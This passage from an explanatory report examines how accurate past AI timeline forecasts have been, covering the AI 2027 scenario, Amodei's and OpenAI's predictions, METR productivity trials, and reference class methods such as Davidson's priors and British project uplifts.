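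To turn a pace into a date, the group stretches the scenario's calendar. Full coding automation comes about 21 months after publication in the scenario. At 65 percent of that pace it takes 21 ÷ 0.65, or 32 months, and superintelligence moves from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The same arithmetic gives these dates for other paces:

| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
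| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |
| 84% | 25 | May 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |
| 58% | 36 | April 2028 |

The choice of average in the first grading therefore moves the date by almost a year. The method also assumes a constant pace. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for that moved the forecast date for coding automation to mid-2028.

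In August 2026 the group estimated that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It assumed 75 percent when it projected that coding would be automated in mid-2027, and noted that 60 percent would move the date to early 2028. The scenario's biggest error was on public attention to AI, which was well below the forecast on the survey the group had chosen. AI was also still speeding up research less than the scenario predicted. The scenario has China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened.

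The rise from 65 percent doesn't prove that progress sped up. The group had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, and had changed how it graded the speed-up of research.

### The authors' own dates

The scenario's dates were earlier than some of its authors' own median dates. According to Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, the authors explained in January 2026 that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027. Lifland's original median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes a company's best engineers and is much faster and cheaper, was 2030. If the 75 percent pace holds, the scenario will have been about seven months too early, but Lifland's own date may be more than two years too late. (His milestone is slightly harder than full coding automation, so the comparison is rough.)

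These dates have since moved later and then earlier. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. METR's time horizons had been doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and new coding agents had impressed both men. These revised dates are for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

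Many other people changed their minds at about the same time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would need another decade to work. Two months later he was calling them a powerful alien tool. Yet since September 2024, Epoch AI's index of about 40 benchmarks had been rising two to three times faster than before. Forecasters were moving their dates later while measured progress was fast, so they may have been reacting to the mood as well as the data.

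FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff contributed to the original timelines forecast, disagreed from the start. It expected superhuman coders in 2032 because research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention would slow progress. In April 2026 it moved its date only one year earlier, to 2031, although it found many parallels between the scenario and real events. In both, for example, a company's model became skilled at hacking as a side effect of learning to code.

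A date in mid-2031 would mean that real progress was only 28 percent as fast as the scenario's (21 months ÷ 75), far below any of the group's averages. FutureSearch must therefore expect progress to slow sharply, or think that these measures are a poor guide to when AI could replace the best engineers. The parallels between the scenario and real events don't settle this, because FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details of a story came true, and some of its matches are loose. For example, it compares a laboratory sidelining or firing individual "AI safety sympathizers" in the scenario with the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the whole of Anthropic.

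### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much shorter-term forecast in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He expected a world in three to six months "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and said that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90 percent of all code produced, which is the natural reading. In October 2025, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with, according to The Hans India's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Claude Now Writes 90% of Code*.

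In January, Fortune (2026) accepted that this was largely true of Anthropic but put AI's share at most other businesses at about 20 to 40 percent. By then it was describing the forecast as "up to 90%" in six to nine months, which is easier to meet than Amodei's original forecast.

Even the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes depends on what you count. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into Anthropic's products and systems. The share passed 90 percent only when scripts and experimental code were included. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase in September 2026 at more than 90 percent, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026).

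The next table grades the forecast against its six-month limit.

| Whose code | When AI's share reached 90% | Duration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, by Amodei's account | By October 2025 | At most 1.2 |
| Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | By September 2026 | At most 3 |
| Most other businesses' | Not by January 2026 | More than 1.7 |

On the natural reading, the forecast was too early. But a forecast that AI would need ten years to write most of Anthropic's code would have been much further off. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of that code.

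The claim about AI writing essentially all code was clearly wrong, since it wasn't true by March 2026 even at Anthropic. But Amodei had said only that it "may" happen, so he could reply that he never predicted it. In the same talk he said Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year, and they did. People tend to repeat bold forecasts and forget the ones that came true without much notice, which makes a speaker's record look worse than it is.

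Other companies' figures for AI-written code are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Google, for example, reported 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in late 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. But Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* (2026) that some companies count new code, some count shipped code and others count work in which AI only helped.

A high share of the code also doesn't mean an equal gain in productivity. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. The filing puts the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter. It is hard to believe that engineers became more than five times as productive in three months.

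### An automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive announced that the company wanted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The company later specified March 2028 for the second goal. Both are forecasts of a company's own project, the kind most likely to be too early.

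OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

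Six months before the deadline, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (AI Productivity, 2026) described a system that would run experiments autonomously, which is a harder test. In OpenAI's own data, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

In November, OpenAI released a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which includes success rates for agents working without help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may have come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents.

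OpenAI met the goal on time under its own definition, which allows human help and sets no minimum success rate. If "intern" meant a system that could usually finish several days' work alone, OpenAI probably missed the goal, since agents fail most tasks that take less than one day.

According to AI Productivity's account, the system was also supposed to make small scientific discoveries by September. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years. OpenAI's forecast for discoveries was therefore too late, with a duration ratio of about 0.6. Its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 remains open.

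### Developers who thought they were faster

Many claims that AI is speeding up research rely on people's impressions of how much faster they work. METR tested such impressions in a trial described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use it.

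The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. But tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent. If a developer had correctly estimated how long the work would take without AI, a plan that counted on the expected saving would have had a duration ratio of 1.19 ÷ 0.76, or about 1.6.

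Outsiders were even further off. Thirty-four economists predicted a saving of 39 percent, and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, predicted 38 percent. In the tutorial study, by contrast, observers had been more cautious than the people doing the work. The developers knew which tasks would take longer, since their predictions had correlations of about 0.6 with actual times, but they misjudged how the tool would affect those times.

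Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to other settings. The projects were large and old, averaging more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that AI could help less. The study also used AI tools from early 2025.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up at about 6 percent and found larger gains for some kinds of work.

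The true gain was probably bigger than the second trial measured. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore can't show whether developers still exaggerate the benefit.

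Their impressions have become more favourable. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both were overstating their gains.

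These impressions now feed into AI timelines. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to forecast coding automation partly from how much AI speeds up coding. In the simplest version of its method, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate until coding is about 20 times as fast as without AI. Kokotajlo assumed a current speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, until May 2028.

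The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Starting from 4 instead of 2 brings the date forward to September 2027, while starting from 1.2, about the gain METR measured for its returning developers, pushes it back to May 2029. Kokotajlo's choice of 2 already discounts what Anthropic's staff reported, but nobody has measured how large the discount should be.

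### A hit rate without a direction

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them itself in the following year's edition. Few AI forecasters have kept a public scorecard for as long. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses.

The overall hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. Of the ten 2025 forecasts, two were right and five were partly right, so the rate is 20 percent if only full hits count and 70 percent if partial hits count fully.

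To decide whether to move the next forecast earlier or later, you need to know the direction of each miss. These percentages don't show that, because the hit rate would be the same whether all 23 missed forecasts were too early or all 23 underestimated what would happen. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022, so the forecast was too early, with a duration ratio of up to 4. Their 2023 forecast that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model also came true after its deadline.

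They erred the other way when they predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline. Other misses were neither too early nor too late. For example, a forecast about AI on people's own devices was right about the trend but named the wrong company, Apple.

The authors say their misses are more about timing than direction, which suggests that their dates are usually too early. But the format makes dates that are too early easier to notice than dates that are too late. A prediction that something will happen within a year counts as a hit even if it happens the next day. A development they thought was five years away never gets onto the list, even if it arrives in six months.

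### What a fair test would need

Companies have reasons to announce early dates and then to declare success, since both may attract investors, customers and recruits. Anthropic's 90 percent figure also advertises its coding product, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes. The figure comes from a stock-market filing, and a company can be sued over false figures in one, so it is probably more reliable than a remark on stage. But Infobae also points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which makes the figure hard to prove false.

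Scenario writers also want attention, and predicting early dates brings them more of it. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing figures that could embarrass it, though it grades them itself.

Vague wording can make a forecasting record as hard to trust as self-interest can. In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over the previous three years AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". With a margin of two years either way, a three-year forecast counts as correct at any duration ratio from 0.33 to 1.67. Karpathy never defined what it would mean for agents to work, so we can't tell from his reversal exactly how wrong he was.

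A fair test would start with a complete list of a forecaster's dated predictions, so that nobody could pick out only the successes or failures afterwards. For each prediction, the forecaster would specify the measure, the population and the amount of human help allowed, and somebody else would judge the outcome. If the date passed without the event, the forecast would stay on the list with a minimum ratio. Forecasters would also give probabilities, as Amodei did in March 2025 when he was 70 to 80 percent confident that AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners in many fields would arrive within two to four years.

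OpenAI could still arrange such a test for its 2028 goal by publishing the research projects an automated researcher must complete and the success rate it must reach, then letting an outside group run the trial. Otherwise, the company could fit its definition of "automated researcher" to whatever it has built by then.

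## Choose past forecasts to compare an AI timeline with

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 can look too early or too late, depending on which past forecasts you compare it with. The company announced the goal in October 2025, about 29 months before the deadline. At the duration ratio of a typical public IT project (1.24), the system would arrive around October 2028. At the ratio for the 2025 survey's Cybench forecast (0.6), it would arrive around March 2027. At the ratio for car companies' promises about driverless cars (3 or more), it would arrive in 2033 or later.

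The reference class problem is that any forecast belongs to many classes of past forecasts with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing which class to use.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, calls arguments over which past cases to use "reference class tennis" (*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, 2010). He was discussing whether machine intelligence would bring sudden, enormous change. One blogger had compared this idea with earlier beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that none of them had come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the start of farming and of industry, after which growth became much faster. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily compare it with the origin of life. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that they chose the right comparison.

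### Two arguments that point in opposite directions

People who expect AI to arrive later than forecast often argue like this:

1. An AI timeline is a plan for a project.
2. Plans for large projects usually run late.
3. The forecaster hasn't already allowed for delay.

The claim about large projects is well supported, at least for time. Whether a timeline is a plan depends on who made it. A laboratory's roadmap is a plan, but an outsider's estimate of when any laboratory will first succeed isn't. The forecaster may also have allowed for delay already. FutureSearch, for example, chose a later date than the one in AI 2027 because it expected research bottlenecks and commercial distractions. Multiplying the time until that date by 1.24 would count some of the same delays twice.

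People who expect AI to arrive earlier than forecast rely on different premises:

1. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress.
2. The new forecast is of the same kind as theirs.
3. Forecasters haven't since corrected themselves.
4. Progress will stay at least as fast as it has been.

Forecasters have underestimated most AI benchmark scores since 2021, but they overestimated progress in robotics and driverless cars. The forecasts that were too low are comparable to a new forecast of a benchmark score, but not to a forecast that employers will replace their engineers. Forecasters also seem to have learned from their earlier errors, since two of the five benchmark forecasts for 2025 were almost exactly right.

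*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes that progress will stay fast. METR had fitted an exponential curve to its 50 percent time horizons. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that growth had been fastest in June 2025, which would mean a plateau could be near. Their curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's.

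That comparison unfairly favours the S-shaped curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling from one minute to two counted as much as doubling from one hour to two. Squared errors in plain time, by contrast, depend almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable. Within about a month of their paper, a new model had a horizon more than twice the longest at the start of the year, so the plateau hadn't arrived.

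Their explanation for the past trend is harder to dismiss. They think gains from bigger models were running out when developers began training models to reason step by step, which kept the overall trend going. If they are right, continued fast progress depends on another new method arriving in time, which a past trend can't guarantee.

Each argument holds for some forecasts but not others. The hardest case is a laboratory's forecast of its own benchmark score, because it is a project plan, which may run late, but forecasts of benchmark scores have usually been too low. You would need a record of laboratories' forecasts of their own scores to know which error is bigger.

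### How similar the past cases must be

In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky wrote that an outside view requires knowing what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". Selecting analogies to support an argument doesn't count. In 2010 he compared a good reference class to a barrel where you have already drawn many similar balls, so you know roughly what the next one will look like.

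A student's past homework forecasts are useful for judging the next one. Suppose a student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days before the deadline and actually finished 1, 1 and 2 days before. If the student now plans to finish the next one eight days early, one day early is a much better guess, even without knowing why the student expects this time to be different.

Hanson's comparison isn't a good one for judging an AI timeline, because it rests on four very different cases. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he treats history as a series of abrupt changes in growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. He extrapolates that the next kind of growth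 would double the economy every week or two. Yudkowsky objected that experiments on predicting when homework will be finished are no evidence that such an extrapolation predicts better than reasoning about how a self-improving AI would work.

Hanson replied that he had made many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion. He sees the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale that measures how much a forecaster relies on familiar, well-tested categories. He pointed out that "intelligence" and "self-improving" are categories too, so Yudkowsky should check how well past predictions that used them had turned out.

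Yudkowsky seems right that base rates working for homework is no reason to expect them to work for four episodes spread over half a billion years. But he preferred to reason about causes and make what he called weak, vague predictions, which won't give you a date. If you need one, you may have to use a reference class that fails his test. Such a class can show that a narrow range is unjustified, but it can't support multiplying a date by exactly 1.24.

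*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that people use the term "outside view" for too many things, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. In one of his examples, a person feels that things usually take longer than expected and doubles a timeline without looking for data. Calling this an outside view makes a guess seem as credible as a reference class forecast.

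Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the term "outside view" and name the method they had used. One reviewer of his essay objected that the distinction it draws was still useful and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Either way, when someone defends a date by "the outside view", it is worth asking which past cases they used and how those turned out.

### Older predictions of AI

Past predictions of human-level AI seem an obvious group to compare a new one with. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. They concluded that the experts' timelines looked no different from the non-experts'.

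That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" actually recorded how each person had arrived at the date. Some people, including Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

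| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. AGI researchers may predict early dates partly because someone who expects AGI in 200 years has less reason to enter the field.

After the correction, every group except the last still tended to put AI 10 to 25 years away. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check were within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which is evidence against the popular explanation that people predict AI just in time to save them from dying.

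If people say AGI is 20 years away whenever you ask them, no single multiplier can correct their forecasts. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030. A 20-year forecast made in 1960 would have a duration ratio of 3.5, and one made in 2010 would have a ratio of 1. You couldn't use the average of those ratios to correct a forecast made in 2026.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and all 15 were necessarily too early. But a prediction that AI would arrive in 2050 couldn't have failed by then, so the 15 failures don't show that the other 80 were too early.

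### What counts as AGI

Some of these predictions were about machines a little below human level and others about superintelligence, but Armstrong used the date as given in both cases. Definitions of AGI still vary. Sarma and colleagues mainly use the term to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defines it as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

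The choice of definition can change an AI timeline more than a correction for bias does. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median wait for full automation of labour was almost four times as long as the wait for machines that outperform people at every task. The correction for a typical late IT project multiplies a forecast by only 1.24.

A definition can also change after somebody makes a forecast. Suppose that in 2015 a researcher predicted AGI by 2035, and by AGI she meant a program that could converse on any subject and pass university exams. By that definition, AGI had arrived by about 2023, so her forecast was far too late, with a ratio of 0.4. By Davidson's definition, AGI still hasn't arrived. If definitions usually get harder to meet as machines improve, scoring old forecasts by new definitions will make forecasters look too optimistic.

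Agreeing on a definition doesn't remove the disagreement. According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### Ambitious research goals

Davidson starts from how often ambitious research succeeds and estimates the chance that AGI will arrive in a given year, rather than correcting an existing forecast. He imagines someone who has been in isolation since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet.

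The mathematician Laplace devised a rule for this kind of problem. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next try is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), as if you had seen one success and one failure before you started counting. For AGI, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious goal.

Davidson therefore chooses a much lower chance for the first year, *p*. In the simplest version of his method, the chance for the next year after *n* failed years is

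1 ÷ (1/*p* + *n*)

His central value for *p* is 1/300, which is like having seen one success and 299 failures beforehand. The years from 1956 to 2026 add 70 failures, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 370, or 0.27 percent. Each further failure lowers that chance slightly. The chance of failing ten more times is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 369/379, so the chance of success within ten years is about 2.6 percent.

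| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI only reduce the starting probability from 1/300 to 1/370. Somebody who always expected AGI to take centuries shouldn't be very surprised that it didn't arrive in a few decades. The result therefore depends mostly on the starting value, which Davidson takes from four more reference classes.

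Davidson considers the most relevant class to be technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because he listed only successes, he conservatively estimates a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which gives a *p* of 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant class, give about 1/170. The other two classes only set upper limits. One is technologies that transform work and society, which are so rare that *p* should be below 1/130. The other is all the transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020, because a high *p* for each would imply an implausible number of breakthroughs. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

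The estimate also depends on what counts as a try. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent when he counted researchers' work, and 15 percent when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because researchers' work and computing power were both growing fast. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear enough idea to have a probability. Davidson's defence is that the tries needn't be real, as long as the formula spreads the probability sensibly over the total effort AGI might need.

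The method ignores how capable current AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its estimates for the next few years too high, because AI was still far from AGI. By 2026, the omission more likely makes them too low.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much this can matter. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used it as an example of a problem that needs new insight, which makes the date of a solution very hard to predict. They added that its age hinted it probably wasn't about to be solved. Using the figure for conjectures (1/170) and the 153 years of failure since 1859, Davidson's formula would have given about a 4 percent chance of a proof by 2026. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026. Events with a 4 percent chance sometimes happen, and this conjecture is a convenient example to pick after the proof. But the formula could not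 account for the arrival of AI that could help prove such conjectures.

### Unfinished cases

Scoring only the events that have already happened makes forecasts look too late, even when they are unbiased. Suppose forecasters predict that many events will each happen in ten years. Half happen sooner and half later, and the natural logarithm of the duration ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7. After five years, about 16 percent of the events will have happened, all of them in half the predicted time or less.

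| Years since the forecasts | Events that have happened | Median duration ratio of those events |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.62 |
| 20 | 84% | 0.87 |
| 40 | 98% | 0.98 |

An analyst who checked after five years and counted only finished cases would shorten every new forecast by more than half. After 20 years, the forecasts for finished cases would still look slightly too late.

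Most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts are for 2030 or later, so the ones that AI has already overtaken must have underestimated the pace of progress. The AI Digest's survey avoids this bias because every question asked for the value at the end of 2025, so forecasts could be too high or too low.

An analyst can correct for this by also counting forecasts whose events have not happened yet. If an unbiased panel with this much scatter forecast 50 events for ten years ahead, about eight should happen within five years. If 20 have happened, the forecasts were probably too late. With the same scatter, 20 of 50 events in five years implies a median time of about six years, or a ratio of actual to forecast time of 0.6. Using only the 20 events that have happened would give a lower ratio and too large a correction.

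### Many questions, few observations

Twenty surprising benchmark results from the same year are weaker evidence than they look, because one better language model can cause all of them. If every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*, then *n* questions tell you as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.8 between them are worth about 1.2 independent questions (20 ÷ 16.2). Five questions from each of four unrelated periods, with the same correlation within each period, would be worth almost five. Counting periods is therefore better than counting questions, and nearly all the well-scored AI forecasts come from the years since 2021.

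The measurements behind AI forecasts have a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Of 71 quantitative findings, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa calculates that the findings are as concentrated as if they were split evenly among 1.85 sources. METR's share partly reflects what Costa collected, since the audit isn't a census, but any flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 findings.

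Only seven of the systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50 percent time horizon, so any prediction of time horizons from compute using these records relies on seven data points. Companies hadn't released enough information to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed models, and none of the 35 open models had a METR horizon.

METR also changed its test. Among seven models that took both versions, if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Joining the two series without adjusting for this could make a change in the test look like faster progress. Costa recommends that a dated forecast state the exact target, the version of the test, the model's tools and budget, and how much the forecast's sources depend on one another.

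### Choose several classes and weigh them

| Past forecasts | Usual error | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the forecaster's own project | Too early | A laboratory's roadmap | Few complete records from AI laboratories |
| Arrivals of new technologies | Either direction | An outsider's long-range date | Vague wording and many unfinished cases |
| AI benchmark forecasts since 2021 | Mostly too late | A test score a year or two ahead | Nearly all from one period of fast progress |
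| AI predictions up to 2012 | Too early, where the date has passed | Showing how widely dates vary | Changing definitions of AI |
| Ambitious research goals | None, because they give a chance per year | A starting point for AGI | Ignores the state of AI today |

It's best to choose the classes before you look at their ratios, because otherwise you will tend to pick the one that gives the answer you expected. The past forecasters should have had a similar role to the new one and predicted the same type of event over a similar length of time. If a class contains only famous failures or early successes, you need the full list it came from to calculate a correction. Without that list, you can use the class only as an illustration.

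By these criteria, the Cybench forecast is a poor guide to OpenAI's 2028 goal, because outsiders made it and it predicted a test score one year ahead. The driverless-car forecasts are a closer match, since companies made them about their own products, but those products also had to work on public streets and meet regulators' requirements. Forecasters of public IT projects were also predicting their own work, but with more familiar technology. Both the driverless-car and IT comparisons suggest a date later than 2028.

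A single reference class is rarely good enough to use alone. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. He also cites work by Monteith and colleagues on combining statistical models. The usual method gives each model a weight but assumes that exactly one of them is right. In their tests, it did worse than a method that looked for the best mixture of models. No reference class for AGI is exactly right, so combining several makes more sense than trying to find the right one.

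For a question about AGI, you can average the probabilities that different classes give for the same date. If research goals give a 3 percent chance by 2036 and a forecast based on recent trends gives 50 percent, the average is about 27 percent with equal weights and about 38 percent with three-quarters of the weight on the trend. The weights are a matter of judgement, so they should be reported with the result. Two classes that rely on the same METR data should share one weight, because they are nearly the same evidence.

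## Correct an AI timeline step by step

Reference class forecasting is a way to correct a plan using the outcomes of similar past plans. Britain has used it on large transport projects since 2004. Flyvbjerg, who helped design the British version, describes three steps. The planner chooses a group of similar finished projects, works out how their overruns were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Without firm evidence that the new project will do better or worse than the others, the planner assumes it will do about the same.

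The planner then decides how much risk of an overrun to accept and adds a percentage, called an uplift, to the estimate. A lower accepted risk requires a higher uplift.

### Roads in Hong Kong

*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) compared estimates from three stages of planning with the final results for 25 large road projects. It left out projects from before 1993, when the government changed how it assessed risk.

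| Stage of the estimate | Extra time, 50% risk of delay | Extra time, 20% risk | Extra cost, 50% risk of overrun | Extra cost, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project broadly accepted | 26% | 75% | 13% | 44% |
| Funds earmarked, design under way | 22% | 53% | 7% | 34% |
| Ready to build | 8% | 26% | −1% | 14% |

At the earliest stage, a planner who expects a road to take 60 months should allow 76 months for an even chance of finishing on time (60 × 1.26), or 105 months for an 80 percent chance. For costs, a government with many projects can accept the lower uplift because savings on some projects help pay for overruns on others, but the owner of a single project usually needs the higher one.

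Flyvbjerg and his co-authors tested their cost uplifts by leaving out one project at a time and recalculating the uplifts from the other 17. The 50 percent uplift would have covered 9 of the 18 projects, and the higher one 14. But the test could hardly have failed, because if you take any 18 different numbers and compare each with the median of the rest, exactly nine will fall below it. By the same arithmetic, the higher uplift had to cover 13 or 14. A real test needs projects that finished after the researchers had calculated the uplifts.

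### A correction that planners undid

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The official uplifts for rail were 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. The engineering firm Arup applied them and got £357 million and £400 million. Arup told the Scottish Parliament that the promoters' figure was optimistic.

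*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how later business cases for the tram abandoned most of this correction. In 2005 the planners classed the tram as a "standard" civil engineering project, although the guidance put light rail in a riskier class. The official data for the standard class came from just three road schemes. That class gave a starting uplift of 44 percent, which the planners cut to 24 percent on the grounds that they were getting better at managing 237 separate risks. By 2007 they had dropped the uplift.

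The remaining risk allowance was 15 percent, which the planners said gave them a 90 percent chance of staying within budget. They had listed possible problems, estimated the likelihood and cost of each, and run a computer simulation. The estimates were mostly expert judgement, so this was still an inside view. Judging by past rail projects, a 90 percent chance required an uplift of nearly 70 percent. The tram ended up 52 percent over budget, which isn't extreme for light rail.

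### Whether the method works

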